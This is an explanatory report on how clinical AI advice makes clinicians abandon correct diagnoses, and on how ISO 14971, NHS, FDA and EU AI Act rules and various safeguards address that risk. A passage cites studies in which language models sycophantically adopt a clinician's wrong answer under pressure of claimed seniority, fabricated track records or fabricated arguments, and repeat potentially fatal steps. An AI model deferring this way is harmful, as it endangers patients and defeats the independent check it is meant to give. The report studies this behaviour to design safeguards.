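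### Who bears the losses

The novices who had AI only while making diagnoses became seven points more accurate, but their sensitivity fell by nine points. They raised fewer false alarms but missed more cancers. A patient who doesn't know whether she has cancer might still accept this if the lower risk of a false alarm outweighed the higher risk of a missed cancer, but that seems unlikely for lung cancer. Among novices who had also trained with the AI, sensitivity was five points higher than without AI, though this result was only borderline significant.

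The argument from each patient's expected gain fails altogether if people can tell beforehand that they are in the group that loses. Suppose that every decision in the CORA study had concerned a different patient, and that 74 of the 736 patients had darker skin, on which the program worked badly. Suppose also that this group had 20 of the 23 harmful reversals and only 10 of the 110 beneficial ones. Their doctors' accuracy would fall by 13.5 percentage points, while accuracy for everyone else would rise by 14.7. The overall gain would still be 11.8 points, and nothing in the published totals would look unusual.

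One can object to this without giving harmful reversals extra weight. On the approach that ignores individual counterfactuals, Sarvet and Stensrud define a treatment as harmful if it lowers the expected outcome for patients with the same relevant features. By that standard, the program harms the 74 patients even though it helps the average patient. The hospital could easily do better by switching the program off for them, which would leave 100 beneficial reversals and three harmful ones, for a net gain of 97 instead of 87.

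Richens and colleagues note that when a treatment helps one group less than others, people usually call it less effective for that group, and harmful only if it does worse than no treatment. If the 74 patients had five beneficial reversals and two harmful ones, withholding the program would make the hospital's results more equal but leave these patients worse off. The gap would still be unfair, and it would be a good reason to demand a better program or choose a competitor's that worked well for everyone.

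A patient's luck depends partly on the doctor. Goldsmith-Pinkham found that some radiologists rejected half of the embolisms the AI flagged, while others accepted nearly all. Two patients with the same false alarm could therefore get different diagnoses depending on who was on duty. This is arbitrary, but a patient may see a different doctor at the next visit, whereas a patient in a badly served group faces the same disadvantage every time.

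Small studies will seldom reveal such a group. CORA raised accuracy for every type of question and every category of disease that Chanda and colleagues examined, but those categories described exam questions, not hospital patients. At the study's overall rate, 74 decisions would include only about two harmful reversals, too few to show whether CORA helped or harmed a group of that size overall.

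## How regulators and hospitals assess the risk

Regulators and hospitals have to decide on a product before anyone knows how many correct clinical judgments it will overturn in practice. Makers of medical devices usually prepare for that decision by following ISO 14971, the international standard for managing device risks. The standard sets no maximum rate for harmful reversals or any other harm. Each maker chooses its own criteria for acceptable risk, follows a fixed sequence of steps and documents the result.

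### The ISO 14971 sequence

The table applies the steps to a program that looks for blood clots on lung scans.

| Step | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A potential source of harm | The program wrongly reports "no clot" |
| Hazardous situation | Circumstances that expose someone to the hazard | A radiologist who saw the clot removes it from her report, so the patient gets no treatment |
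| Harm | Injury or damage to health | The patient dies or has lasting heart or lung damage |
| Severity | How bad the harm is | Serious |
| Probability | How likely the harm is | An estimate, such as 6 in 10,000 scans |
| Controls | Measures that reduce the probability or the severity | The radiologist records her own reading first |
| Remaining risk | The risk that is left with the controls in place | A new estimate of probability and severity |
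| Benefit-risk judgement | Whether the benefits outweigh the remaining risk | Clots found because of the program, set against the harm it causes |

The wrong report harms the patient only because it leads the radiologist, who had seen the clot, to change her mind. The maker has to include this reversal in its risk analysis even if a careful radiologist would have stood firm, because ISO 14971 covers foreseeable misuse as well as correct use. The radiologist also used the program as the maker intended. It can correct missed clots only if radiologists sometimes change their minds, so harmful reversals are a foreseeable result of correct use.

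ISO 14971 also ranks the controls. A maker should first try to make the design safe, then add protective measures, and use warnings and training only for the risk that remains. An instruction to "use your own clinical judgement" is a warning, so it ranks last. The maker must also check whether each control creates new risks. If the remaining risk doesn't meet the maker's criteria and no practical control would reduce it, the product can go ahead only if evidence shows that its benefits outweigh that risk.

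### A worked hazard-log entry

A hazard log is a running list of hazards, with the estimated risk and the controls for each. Suppose that a hospital uses the clot program on 10,000 scans a year. All the percentages here are illustrative:

- The radiologist is right and the program wrong in 3% of cases: 10,000 × 3% = 300 cases.
- She gives way in 20% of those: 300 × 20% = 60 harmful reversals.
- Serious harm follows 10% of the reversals: 60 × 10% = 6 serious harms.

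A real log would have separate entries for clots the program misses and clots it reports that aren't there, because an untreated clot and an unnecessary blood thinner cause different injuries. The single entry is enough to show where each control acts.

| Change | Number affected | Harmful reversals | Serious harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 60 | 6 |
| Use the program on half as many scans | 10,000 falls to 5,000 | 30 | 3 |
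| Install a program that contradicts correct radiologists half as often | 3% falls to 1.5% | 30 | 3 |
| Help radiologists to resist wrong advice | 20% falls to 10% | 30 | 3 |
| Catch more mistakes before they injure the patient | 10% falls to 5% | 60 | 3 |
| Require radiologists to follow the program | 20% rises to 100% | 300 | 30 |

A hospital could easily introduce a rule like the one in the last row as a safety measure, although it is not a control. The maker's log might not include the rule, since the hospital would write it after buying the program.

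The hospital can get the number of scans from its records, but the three percentages are usually unknown. The maker should know how often the program is wrong, but probably won't know the first percentage, which is how often the program is wrong and a radiologist would have been right. If the program errs in 8% of cases, this percentage can't be above 8%, and it will be lower if radiologists make some of the same mistakes. Estimating the second percentage requires a first judgement from each clinician. The CORA study had these judgements, but its data could only narrow the share who gave way to between about 22% and 49%. The third percentage is often the hardest to estimate, because reader studies use stored cases and so never change anyone's treatment.

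The uncertainties in the three percentages multiply into a much larger one. Suppose the first could be anywhere from 1.5% to 6%, the second from 10% to 50% and the third from 5% to 20%. The program would then cause anywhere from one serious harm every 16 months to 60 a year. A log that gives only the figure 6 omits this range. Under ISO 14971, a maker that can't estimate a probability must list the possible consequences and use those to judge the risk.

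The maker can also easily count the radiologist's review twice. The 20% already accounts for her review of the program's advice, since she keeps her own answer in 240 of the 300 cases. If the maker then lists "a radiologist reviews every result" as a control and assumes that this catches 80% of errors, the maker will record 12 reversals in the log instead of 60, even though nothing about the program or the hospital has changed.

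A hazard log is also a poor place to judge a control that reduces benefits. Suppose the program corrects 180 errors a year, 10% of which would have caused serious harm. It prevents 18 serious harms a year, but also causes 6 through harmful reversals. A strongly worded warning might halve the number of harmful reversals, preventing 3 of the 6. But if it also led radiologists to reject a quarter of the corrections they used to accept, 4.5 of the 18 harms would no longer be prevented. The log's entry for harmful reversals would improve, even though patients would suffer 1.5 more serious harms a year overall.

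### NHS standards for makers and users

In England, the standard DCB0129 applies to companies that make health software, and DCB0160 applies to organisations that use it, including hospitals and general practices. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that makers must manage clinical risks in proportion to their seriousness, keep safety documents, and have a clinical safety officer throughout development. As in ISO 14971, the aim is to reduce each risk to an acceptable level, according to the NHS's *DCB standards vs ISO 14971*. Users must assess and manage the risks of installing and using the software.

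Giving both the maker and the hospital a duty makes sense because neither can fill in the whole hazard log alone. The maker can test the program on thousands of stored scans, but only the hospital knows how many radiologists work at night, whether anyone checks their reports, and what happens to a nurse who ignores an alert. If a hospital tells its staff to follow every alert, it should raise the 20% in its own log, regardless of the figure in the maker's log.

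NHS England calls the standards "mandatory" and lists clinical decision support among the systems they cover. But according to the supporting information for the review of the standards, health bodies need only "have regard to" the current versions, which date from 2018. Parliament has since strengthened the law. In July 2025, a duty to comply with information standards replaced the duty to have regard to them, and in February 2026 the law extended to IT suppliers. NHS England expects future revisions of the two standards to use these powers, but the 2018 versions do not.

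NHS England held 11 focus groups on its digital clinical safety standards between January and July 2025. All of them named the governance of AI as a gap, and participants also wanted better monitoring after installation and clearer consequences for organisations that don't comply. NHS England accepts that the standards do not adequately address the risks of AI. Its *Review of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* describes a public consultation that ran from 29 June to 11 September 2026, and NHS England has promised to publish a response with proposed revisions.

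### The bowtie analysis

A bowtie analysis is a diagram with an unwanted event in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. Barriers on the left make the event less likely, and barriers on the right limit the damage if it happens. *Exploring the risks of automation bias in healthcare artificial intelligence applications* (Abdelwanis, Alarafati and colleagues, 2024) uses this method to examine the causes and consequences of automation bias in AI decision support.

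For a hospital's own log, the harmful reversal would be a better event to put in the middle of the diagram than automation bias. Automation bias is a tendency, so a hospital can't record when it occurred. The left side would then include causes unrelated to trust in machines, such as a protocol that punishes disagreement. A second opinion before surgery would go on the right, because it can protect the patient but comes too late to stop the first doctor from changing her mind.

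The diagram makes a route to harm harder to overlook and can show that every barrier depends on the same tired person, but it doesn't provide the three unknown percentages.

### FDA guidance on decision support

Much American decision support never goes through device regulation. In 2016, Congress removed some of it from the legal definition of a medical device, and so from oversight by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) notes that the agency revised its interpretation of that law on 6 January 2026, replacing guidance from 2022. The current guidance, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), was reissued on 29 January with a minor correction. It is not legally binding, but it describes which products the agency intends to regulate.

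Software is not a device if it meets all four of these criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a signal or pattern from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions or gives her recommendations about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
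4. It lets her independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she is not meant to rely primarily on them.

The FDA's many examples make it possible to place most of the systems that researchers have studied for harmful reversals.

| Software | Status under the guidance |
|---|---|
| Alert that two drugs interact | Not a device, if the prescriber can review the basis for the alert |
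| Program that classifies moles or marks mammograms | Device, because it analyses an image |
| Program that diagnoses an irregular rhythm from a heart tracing | Device, because it analyses a pattern |
| Sepsis alarm | Device, because it gives a specific diagnosis or directive and supports an urgent decision |
| Score for future heart disease, based on ordinary clinical data | FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules |
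| The same score, but for the next 24 hours | Device that FDA intends to regulate |

The fourth criterion bears most directly on harmful reversals. The FDA recommends that makers meet it by stating the software's purpose and the information it needs, and by describing in plain language how they developed and tested it. The software should also show facts about the individual patient that could affect the advice, such as missing test results. The agency gives the example of a program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram and was trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinics. The program fails the criterion because it doesn't show the doctor which facts from the patient's record it used or which ones most influenced its suggestions, and it gives too little detail about the training cases for her to judge whether they resemble her own patients. The FDA therefore considers the program a device,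 because she can't properly review its advice.

The FDA believes automation bias increases in urgent situations because users have too little time to consider other information. Software for urgent decisions therefore fails the fourth criterion, however well its recommendations are explained. The 2022 guidance put this restriction under the third criterion. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the move leaves the agency's overall approach unchanged, and that makers still don't know exactly when a decision counts as urgent. The FDA's examples treat a forecast of a heart attack within a day as urgent, but not a forecast of death within 90 days of a lung transplant. They also treat software that predicts a hospital admission for heart failure as urgent without giving a time limit, which leaves some cases unsettled.

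The FDA has relaxed its position on software that gives a single answer. It still reads the third criterion as covering lists of options, so a specific diagnosis or treatment directive fails it. But if only one option is clinically appropriate, and the software meets the other criteria, the agency now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules. A program may therefore recommend one antibiotic, or give one diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable".

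This makes sense when the program is right, since adding bad alternatives to a correct answer would help nobody. But when a program that shows only one answer causes a harmful reversal, the correct answer isn't on the screen, which implies to the clinician that her diagnosis isn't worth listing. The condition for the relaxed treatment isn't met in those cases. A maker can only judge beforehand that single answers will usually be appropriate, and it would need the program's error rate on difficult patients to know how often that judgement will be wrong.

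### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU will require human oversight of decision support that counts as both a medical device and a high-risk AI system. Under the AI Act as it stood on 27 July 2026 (European Commission, *Article 14*), makers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. They must also supply each system in a way that enables those people to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output in any particular situation. The people overseeing the system must also be able to remain aware that they may over-rely on it, a tendency the Act calls automation bias.

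The right to disregard the output covers clinicians who feel they have to comply, like the nurse who believed she could not ignore a sepsis alert. The law demands much less when the output persuades the clinician, which is the problem the duty about awareness addresses. A maker could arguably meet that duty with a clear warning and good training materials, even if clinicians deferred to the system just as often afterwards. In the *Trust or Verify?* trial, planted errors lowered physicians' scores even though they had just completed 20 hours of training on AI.

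In *Automation bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier object that the law divides responsibility for the bias unevenly between makers and users, and that its focus on makers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of over-reliance. The point about context seems right for hospitals. A maker can provide a button for rejecting the advice, but it can't stop a hospital from disciplining those who press it. Article 26 of the Act does require hospitals and other users to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A nurse who needs a doctor's permission to disagree would presumably lack that authority, so some hospitals would have to change their protocols or name a different overseer.

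The European Union's rules for high-risk AI do not apply to medical devices yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2027, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed this to 2 August 2028. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* explains that AI devices count as high-risk if device law requires an outside body to assess them, as it does for most decision support that counts as a device. Makers of high-risk devices will have to satisfy both device law and the AI rules.

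Products already on the market by then will be exempt from the rules unless their makers significantly change the design. So a hospital could install a program in July 2028 and use it for years without Article 14 applying to it. However, makers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design stays the same. That deadline may apply to many public hospitals, depending on how national regulators interpret "public authorities".

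The duties could also shrink before they take effect. The same regulation, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires the European Commission to specify by 2 August 2027 which of the AI Act's requirements it will limit because other product laws already give equal protection. Article 14 is among the requirements it may limit. The regulation also weakened a general duty to train staff, so organisations must now support their staff's understanding of AI but need not guarantee any particular level of it. The European Commission (2025) has separately proposed a revision of device law that would amend the AI Act's list of product laws. According to Taylor Wessing, that proposal would make device law the main framework for medical devices and apply the AI Act to them only to a limited extent.

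### What makers must show before sale

Regulators could learn about harmful reversals from the reader studies that makers run before sale, but the rules don't necessarily require makers to report them. For example, the US regulation on software that helps readers judge whether a lesion is cancer, 21 CFR 892.2060, requires makers to show that the software improves readers' performance, using measures of accuracy such as sensitivity, specificity and predictive value, but not to count right answers that became wrong.

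A regulator who sees only average accuracy can't distinguish a program that corrected 6 missed cancers and caused 1 miss from one that corrected 17 and caused 12, because both reduced misses by 5. The second program might still be worth having, but its maker would have much more reason to find out why readers changed their minds about 12 cancers they had correctly identified.

Makers could often count reversals without running a new experiment. If the same readers judged the same cases with and without the program, the maker already has the figures and could publish them in a small table. The table should separately list right answers that readers abandoned even though the program agreed with those answers. If different readers worked with and without the program, the maker can give only a range for the number of reversals. Regulators can ask for more information than a regulation lists,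 so they may have seen counts that makers never published.

The FDA's guidance for software outside the device rules leaves the same gap. The agency recommends that makers describe the studies that validated the algorithm and identify groups of patients in whom it performs unevenly or hasn't been tested. This helps a doctor judge how often the algorithm is right, but not how often it has misled other doctors. The agency also says makers may "in some cases" need usability testing to check whether their software allows independent review. It doesn't specify that these tests should include wrong advice, without which no harmful reversals can occur.

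### Whether incident reports would reveal a reversal

Once a device is in use, US rules require makers and hospitals to report deaths and serious injuries that it may have caused or contributed to, including through a user's error. A death or serious injury that follows a harmful reversal could therefore qualify, but makers and hospitals might not recognise that it does.

When the radiologist removed the clot from her report, her final reading became "no clot", the same as the program's. If the patient later dies of the clot, an investigator will see that the two readings matched and may reasonably conclude that the clot was hard to see and both missed it. The case would then be classified as a false confirmation or a shared error. Only a record of what she thought before she saw the program's answer could show that she had been right. She may not remember her first reading, particularly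 if the program's answer led her to believe that she had never really seen anything.

Errors are easier to discover when a clinician follows the software but still disagrees with it than when the software changes the clinician's mind. A nurse who carries out a blood draw she believes is unnecessary can report it right away. Incident systems will therefore tend to collect complaints about rigid protocols and miss the cases in which software persuaded the clinician. A hospital with hundreds of complaints about alerts and none about its image-reading program can't conclude that the program is safer.

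The hazard log suggests how few reports to expect. Of the six serious harms a year, suppose that three are recognized as the result of a wrong diagnosis, that someone suspects the program in one of those three, and that a record of the radiologist's first reading survives in one in ten of the suspected cases. The hospital would then identify a harmful reversal about once a decade. These numbers are invented too, but a hospital could be far more vigilant than this and still go years without a report. Most of the 54 reversals a year that cause no serious harm would go unrecorded, though each could help show what misleads radiologists.

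Better reporting still wouldn't show how often radiologists give way to wrong advice. To calculate that rate, a hospital also needs the cases in which they resisted it, and nobody files an incident report about a patient who got the right diagnosis. Reports can still show that a particular failure happens, which may be enough to justify a warning or a closer look at the program. Software that isn't legally a device falls outside the device reporting rules, so the record of its failures depends on what the hospital chooses to keep.

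### The case for relying on clinicians, and the evidence against it

Both the FDA's fourth criterion and Article 14 depend on a clinician or other overseer who can recognise wrong advice and reject it. This is reasonable because a clinician can examine the patient, talk to the family and notice something that never reached the record. The FDA describes the ideal user as someone who combines the software's recommendation with other facts she knows. A clinician can also respond to a failure that nobody anticipated in testing, which a fixed rule can't do.

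Clinician review also works some of the time. The CORA physicians kept about two-thirds of their correct answers when wrong advice contradicted them. Regulators also have to compare review with the practical alternatives. If every drug alert and guideline search needed the FDA's permission, hospitals would wait longer for software that catches serious mistakes, and small developers might never produce it.

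The evidence casts doubt on the assumption that clinicians will review advice well if they have the time and the information. The medical students in the prescribing experiment had both, but they still usually prescribed the dangerous drug when the software failed to warn them. The FDA may be right that urgency makes automation bias worse, but its only citation on automation bias is a 2004 paper from an aerospace conference, and there is little clinical evidence on time pressure. Excluding urgent decisions removes one setting in which review is likely to fail, but it gives little assurance that clinicians will review advice well in other settings.

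Showing clinicians the basis for a recommendation may not help much either, since CORA's citations and GPT-4o's explanations often led people to accept wrong answers. But the FDA asks for more than a citation or a paragraph of reasoning. For instance, a notice that a blood result is missing could give a doctor a specific reason to doubt that particular recommendation, and those experiments didn't test the effect of such notices.

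A more basic limitation of general information about a program's accuracy is that it doesn't help a doctor recognise the program's errors. If she learns from the validation study that the program is right more often than she is, she has a good reason to follow it, and her patients might be better off on average if she did. But she would then be relying primarily on the software, which the fourth criterion is supposed to prevent.

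The American test concerns what the maker intends, so software can meet the fourth criterion by enabling doctors to review its advice, even if few ever do. To find out whether clinicians can protect patients from a product's mistakes, its maker would have to record their first answers, show them advice that is sometimes wrong, and count how many correct answers they kept and how many corrections they accepted.

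## Safeguards and what they cost

A hospital could prevent every harmful reversal by switching its software off, but it would also lose every correction. Anyone judging a milder safeguard needs to know how many harmful reversals it prevents and how many corrections it blocks. The safeguard is worthwhile if the harmful reversals it prevents, with any extra weight the hospital gives them, count for more than the corrections it blocks.

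Few safeguards have been measured for both their benefits and their drawbacks. *Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems*, which maps earlier reviews of the subject, found that those reviews mostly recommend safeguards without assessing whether they work. Some experiments have tested safeguards, and several show a drawback that the recommendations omit.

### Recording a human judgement first

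In *AI and XAI Second Opinion*, Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024) advise physicians to decide before they consult an AI. They worry most about false confirmation, where the AI agrees with a doctor's mistake, which they think is very hard to detect because people welcome agreement. A doctor who decides first at least has her own view to compare with the AI's. But deciding first can't prevent false confirmation, so they also recommend nudges that remind doctors of the risk.

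Clinicians may benefit less from good advice if they make a diagnosis before seeing it. In *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs*, Kostopoulou, Rosen and colleagues (2014) randomised 297 general practitioners to three groups, and each doctor questioned and diagnosed nine simulated patients. One group worked alone and got 63% of diagnoses right. Another saw a list of possible diagnoses before asking any questions and got 69% right. The third gave a diagnosis first, then saw a list of the conditions that their questions had not ruled out, and got 65% right. Only the early list improved accuracy by a statistically significant amount over working alone.

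Kostopoulou and colleagues point out that doctors form their first hypotheses within seconds, and that these hypotheses affect what they ask and how they interpret the answers. By the time late advice arrives, they may have stopped looking for alternatives. But the experiment provides little evidence about harmful reversals, because the full list for each patient always included the right diagnosis.

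In *From Tool to Teammate*, overall scores didn't differ significantly between physicians who saw the AI's opinion before deciding and those who saw it after. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, those who saw it before deciding scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16). Among the physicians who decided first, scores on these parts rose in 52 cases after they saw the AI's opinion and fell in 12. Most of the falls were one point out of four, so they weren't all harmful reversals.

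Recording an answer first doesn't seem to take much time. Physicians who decided first spent about a minute longer on each case, which could be chance. The difference was a minute and a half once the researchers excluded people who hadn't followed the instructions. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), 19 veterinary radiologists took no longer when they had to make a provisional decision before seeing the AI's findings.

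None of these figures measures how many harmful reversals the rule prevents. To find out, researchers would need to randomise the order, make some of the advice wrong, and compare final accuracy separately for right and wrong advice. The evidence that the rule has drawbacks is currently better than the evidence that it prevents harmful reversals. The strongest reason to record a first judgement may be that a hospital can't count reversals without one.

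### Hiding the clinician's answer from the AI

Some of the disadvantage of deciding first in *From Tool to Teammate* may come from the way the physicians consulted the AI. Those who decided first pasted their answers into the system along with the case. The system was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but they still influenced its analysis. In a sample of 29 cases, the AI's list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI had not seen a physician's answer. The physicians who decided first therefore got a second opinion that partly repeated their own.

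Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested 21 versions of eight language models on 61 published cases. They gave each model the case alone, with an expert's reasoning, or with misleading reasoning that left out the correct diagnosis. The misleading reasoning lowered the rate at which models listed the correct diagnosis by 5.4 percentage points on average and by 29.8 for GPT-4o. GPT-5's rate fell by 10.4 points without extended reasoning but by only 1.7 to 4.4 at its higher reasoning settings, and Gemini 3 Pro's rate barely fell.

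GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of the misleading next steps that clinicians had rated as potentially fatal, and even GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting repeated 25.9%.

A model's second opinion can also depend on who asks for it. Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making*, gave three models 308 exam-style questions and a clinician's preferred answer to each. When that answer differed from the model's own, Claude Sonnet 5 adopted it 3.5% of the time if it supposedly came from a medical student and 14.4% if it supposedly came from a specialist. A made-up record of nine out of nine correct answers also made the clinician more persuasive. When given a fabricated but plausible argument for a wrong answer, models abandoned about 30% of the answers they had originally got right.

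Hiding the clinician's answer also has a drawback, because a model that sees a correct answer is less likely to contradict it. In Lopez's tests, seeing the expert's reasoning made models 20.4 percentage points more likely to list the correct diagnosis, partly because they could copy it from the reasoning. In Zhu's tests, GPT-4o corrected 58% of its mistakes after seeing a correct argument attributed to a medical student.

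Take again a clinician who is right in 80 cases out of 100 and a machine that is right in 90, with independent errors on yes-or-no questions. If the machine also changes its mind at the rates of 58% and 30%, the results are roughly these:

| Per 100 cases | Clinician's answer hidden | Clinician's answer and reasons shown |
|---|---|---|
| Machine contradicts a right clinician | 8 | 3 |
| Machine contradicts a wrong clinician | 18 | 13 |
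| Both are wrong | 2 | 7 |

A clinician who always followed the machine would get about as many right answers whether or not it was shown her answer first. If it was, she would have fewer harmful reversals but more than three times as many false confirmations, and she would probably take the machine's agreement as independent support.

A hospital can get some of the benefits of both independence and discussion by having the AI answer from the case alone, storing that answer, and only then letting it see and discuss the clinician's answer. Complete independence is harder to achieve because, as Kostopoulou and colleagues note, a doctor's hypothesis can influence which facts she gathers and enters. Hiding her conclusion from the AI doesn't remove that influence from the notes.

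If the AI has to see the clinician's answer, it can also be told explicitly that the clinician is uncertain. Lopez and colleagues found that this recovered the accuracy lost to misleading reasoning in three models. They also ran each case 20 times and kept only the suggestions that appeared in more than half of the runs. This reduced the repetition of potentially fatal steps from 32.1% to 5.3%, but a hospital would have to pay for the extra runs.

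### Withholding advice that tends to mislead

In 2023, researchers in Beijing proposed in the *Journal of the American Medical Informatics Association* that an AI should stay silent when its advice is more likely to mislead than to help. They developed the method on knee scans:

1. Forty clinicians each examined 200 MRI scans for a torn ligament, once with AI advice and once without, two weeks apart and in random order.
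2. The researchers compared the 8,000 pairs of answers. Correct advice had put a wrong clinician right 833 times, and wrong advice had misled a correct one 132 times.
3. They built a statistical model to predict both events from the AI's output (a number from 0 to 1), the clinician's specialty and the difficulty of the scan.
4. They found that the AI was more likely to mislead than to correct when its output was between about 0.10 and 0.88, as it was for 16 of the scans.
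5. For those 16 scans, they replaced each clinician's assisted answer with the unassisted one, as if the AI had said nothing.

Harmful reversals after wrong advice fell from 132 to 77 (41.7%), and corrections fell from 833 to 806. The researchers call this a reduction in automation bias, but they counted reversals. The method prevented 55 harmful reversals but also 27 corrections, which is a net benefit even if both count equally.

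These figures are estimates, and probably optimistic ones. The researchers chose the range of outputs to withhold and tested it on the same answers, and no clinician worked with an AI that sometimes withheld its output. The remaining 77 reversals happened when the AI's output was outside that range, usually because it was wrong with high confidence, so withholding uncertain outputs can't prevent them.

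Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, tested a similar idea on emergency department records from two hospitals. They used a second program, called an auditor, to decide which predictions to hide. The triage task was to predict death or intensive care, and the discharge task was to predict a return within 30 days. The table shows how well each arrangement separated patients who had the outcome from those who didn't, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The ranges cover three kinds of auditor.

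| Task and hospital | Program alone | Clinicians alone | All predictions shown | Some predictions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage, Vanderbilt | 0.868 | 0.772 | 0.796 | 0.773–0.784 |
| Triage, Beth Israel | 0.881 | 0.804 | 0.837 | 0.806–0.811 |
| Discharge, Vanderbilt | 0.814 | 0.905 | 0.814 | 0.905–0.914 |
| Discharge, Beth Israel | 0.829 | 0.927 | 0.821 | 0.885–0.917 |

Hiding predictions lost at least half of the program's improvement in triage, where it was better than the clinicians. At discharge, where the clinicians were better, hiding predictions undid most of the damage the program had done, though Beth Israel would have done better still by switching it off.

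Brown and colleagues took clinicians' original decisions from the records and simulated how the clinicians would respond to the program. The simulated clinicians accepted a prediction only if it made the patient seem sicker. The simulation therefore could not capture the harm done when a program wrongly reassures a worried doctor, which is often the more dangerous error.

Clinicians also have to interpret a missing prediction. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), clinicians decided how to treat simulated patients with acute respiratory failure, which can have several causes at once. The researchers withheld potentially harmful predictions and told the clinicians that the AI had abstained. This reduced the harm from bad advice overall, but clinicians more often failed to treat a condition the patient had. Perhaps some of them took the missing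 prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong. The researchers also assumed a mechanism that could identify the harmful predictions, which a hospital would first have to build.

Brown and colleagues worry that if users learn that the auditor hides unreliable advice, they may trust the advice they see even more. An outdated auditor would then let new kinds of error through to clinicians who had become less careful. An auditor could also deny some groups of patients the program's benefits by hiding most of its predictions about them, though this did not happen in the simulations.

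It may be harder to get language models to withhold advice at the right times. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) cites evidence that models with high diagnostic accuracy don't necessarily abstain when they should. It distinguishes between two alternatives to answering, asking for more information about the patient and passing the case to a clinician. Asking seems better than silence when the doubt comes from a missing test result, because the clinician learns what to check.

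Hospitals could also withhold only part of the advice, such as the written explanation, or use shortlists designed to keep expected harm below a chosen limit.

### Warnings and training

Warnings are easy to add and seem to help a little. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, asked people to classify images of invented tissue samples by whether dark or light cells were more common. An AI gave advice on the first 60 images and made the same kind of mistake repeatedly. Participants then classified another 25 images without the AI, which showed whether they had picked up its bias.

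In an experiment with 175 people, those told that the AI was wrong 20% of the time followed its bad advice less than those told that it was right 80% of the time, although the two statements mean the same thing. In another, with 198 people, a general warning about AI errors and biases also made people less likely to adopt the AI's bias. But in a third, with 243 people, those who were warned and had the AI still made more errors than those who worked without it.

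That result also limits what the experiments can show about the downsides of warnings. People did better without this AI, so they had little to lose by ignoring it. Measuring how many valid corrections people reject because of a warning would take an experiment with a program that improves their decisions.

The classification task required no medical knowledge, so the results are weak evidence about clinicians. Matute's other 2026 experiments involved 223 physicians but tested whether they would accept a meaningless classification, not whether a warning would protect them.

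The knee scan experiment comes closer to testing warnings on clinicians. Researchers first showed all 40 clinicians examples of right and wrong AI diagnoses and told them not to rely on the AI completely, especially when its confidence was low. A coloured indicator then showed the AI's confidence beside each diagnosis. Clinicians were still misled most often in a range where the displayed confidence was only 25%. Despite the warnings, there were 132 reversals. The warnings may have prevented others, but the experiment had no unwarned group for comparison.

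After his 2023 mammogram experiment, Dratsch proposed similar measures, according to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA): displaying the system's confidence, teaching users how it reasons, and making them feel accountable for their decisions. The knee scan results cast doubt on the first measure. Accountability could also work against a correct clinician if she thinks agreeing with the machine is easier to defend.

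Training did not fully protect the physicians in *Trust or Verify?* either. *Beyond Automation* argues that a clinician can't properly supervise a system unless she has enough knowledge, authority, time, information and independence to challenge it. Training can improve her knowledge but can't give her authority or time.

### Sending disagreements to another clinician

Kempt and Nagel would ask for a human second opinion only when the AI substantially disagrees with the doctor. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, Jongsma and Sand would ask for one every time, which could also catch false confirmations. The choice depends largely on how common false confirmations are, but Rosenbacke and colleagues' claim that they are pervasive rests on simulations.

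The AI and the unaided clinician disagreed about at least 17.7% of the knee scans, or about 35 of each clinician's 200. Reviewing the scans on which they agreed as well would have added more than 160 to the workload, to find at most about one shared mistake in every 40. Some hospitals might accept that extra work for suspected cancer, but few could manage it for every scan.

A hospital worried mainly about harmful reversals could review even fewer cases by selecting only those in which the clinician abandons her first answer after the AI contradicts it. This happened with about 12.1% of the knee scans. In 10.4% the change was a correction, and in 1.7% it was a harmful reversal. The reviewer would therefore have to be very good, because most of the changes were right. If she judges a share *a* of these cases correctly, whichever kind they are, then for every 100 scans:

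- harmful reversals prevented: 1.7 × *a*
- corrections lost: 10.4 × (1 − *a*)

A reviewer who is right 86% of the time would block as many of the software's corrections as its harmful reversals, so a less accurate reviewer would do more harm than good. If a harmful reversal counts twice as much as a correction, the threshold falls to 75%. Without help, the clinicians in this study read about 87% of all scans correctly, but they would probably do worse on the disputed ones, which tend to be harder. The review should therefore go to a specialist rather than to whichever colleague is free. A hospital could also limit review to the changes that would do most damage if wrong, such as deleting a suspected cancer from a report.

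The machine's answer may mislead a reviewer in the same way it misled the first clinician. Gaube and colleagues suggest that the advice in their experiment anchored physicians to a diagnosis and led them to look for features that fitted it. Hiding only the machine's answer isn't enough, because the first clinician's final report may already repeat it. Earlier radiology reports can similarly pass one reader's mistake on to the next. *Role of AI in diagnostic imaging error reduction* relays the advice to read previous reports only after interpreting the images oneself.

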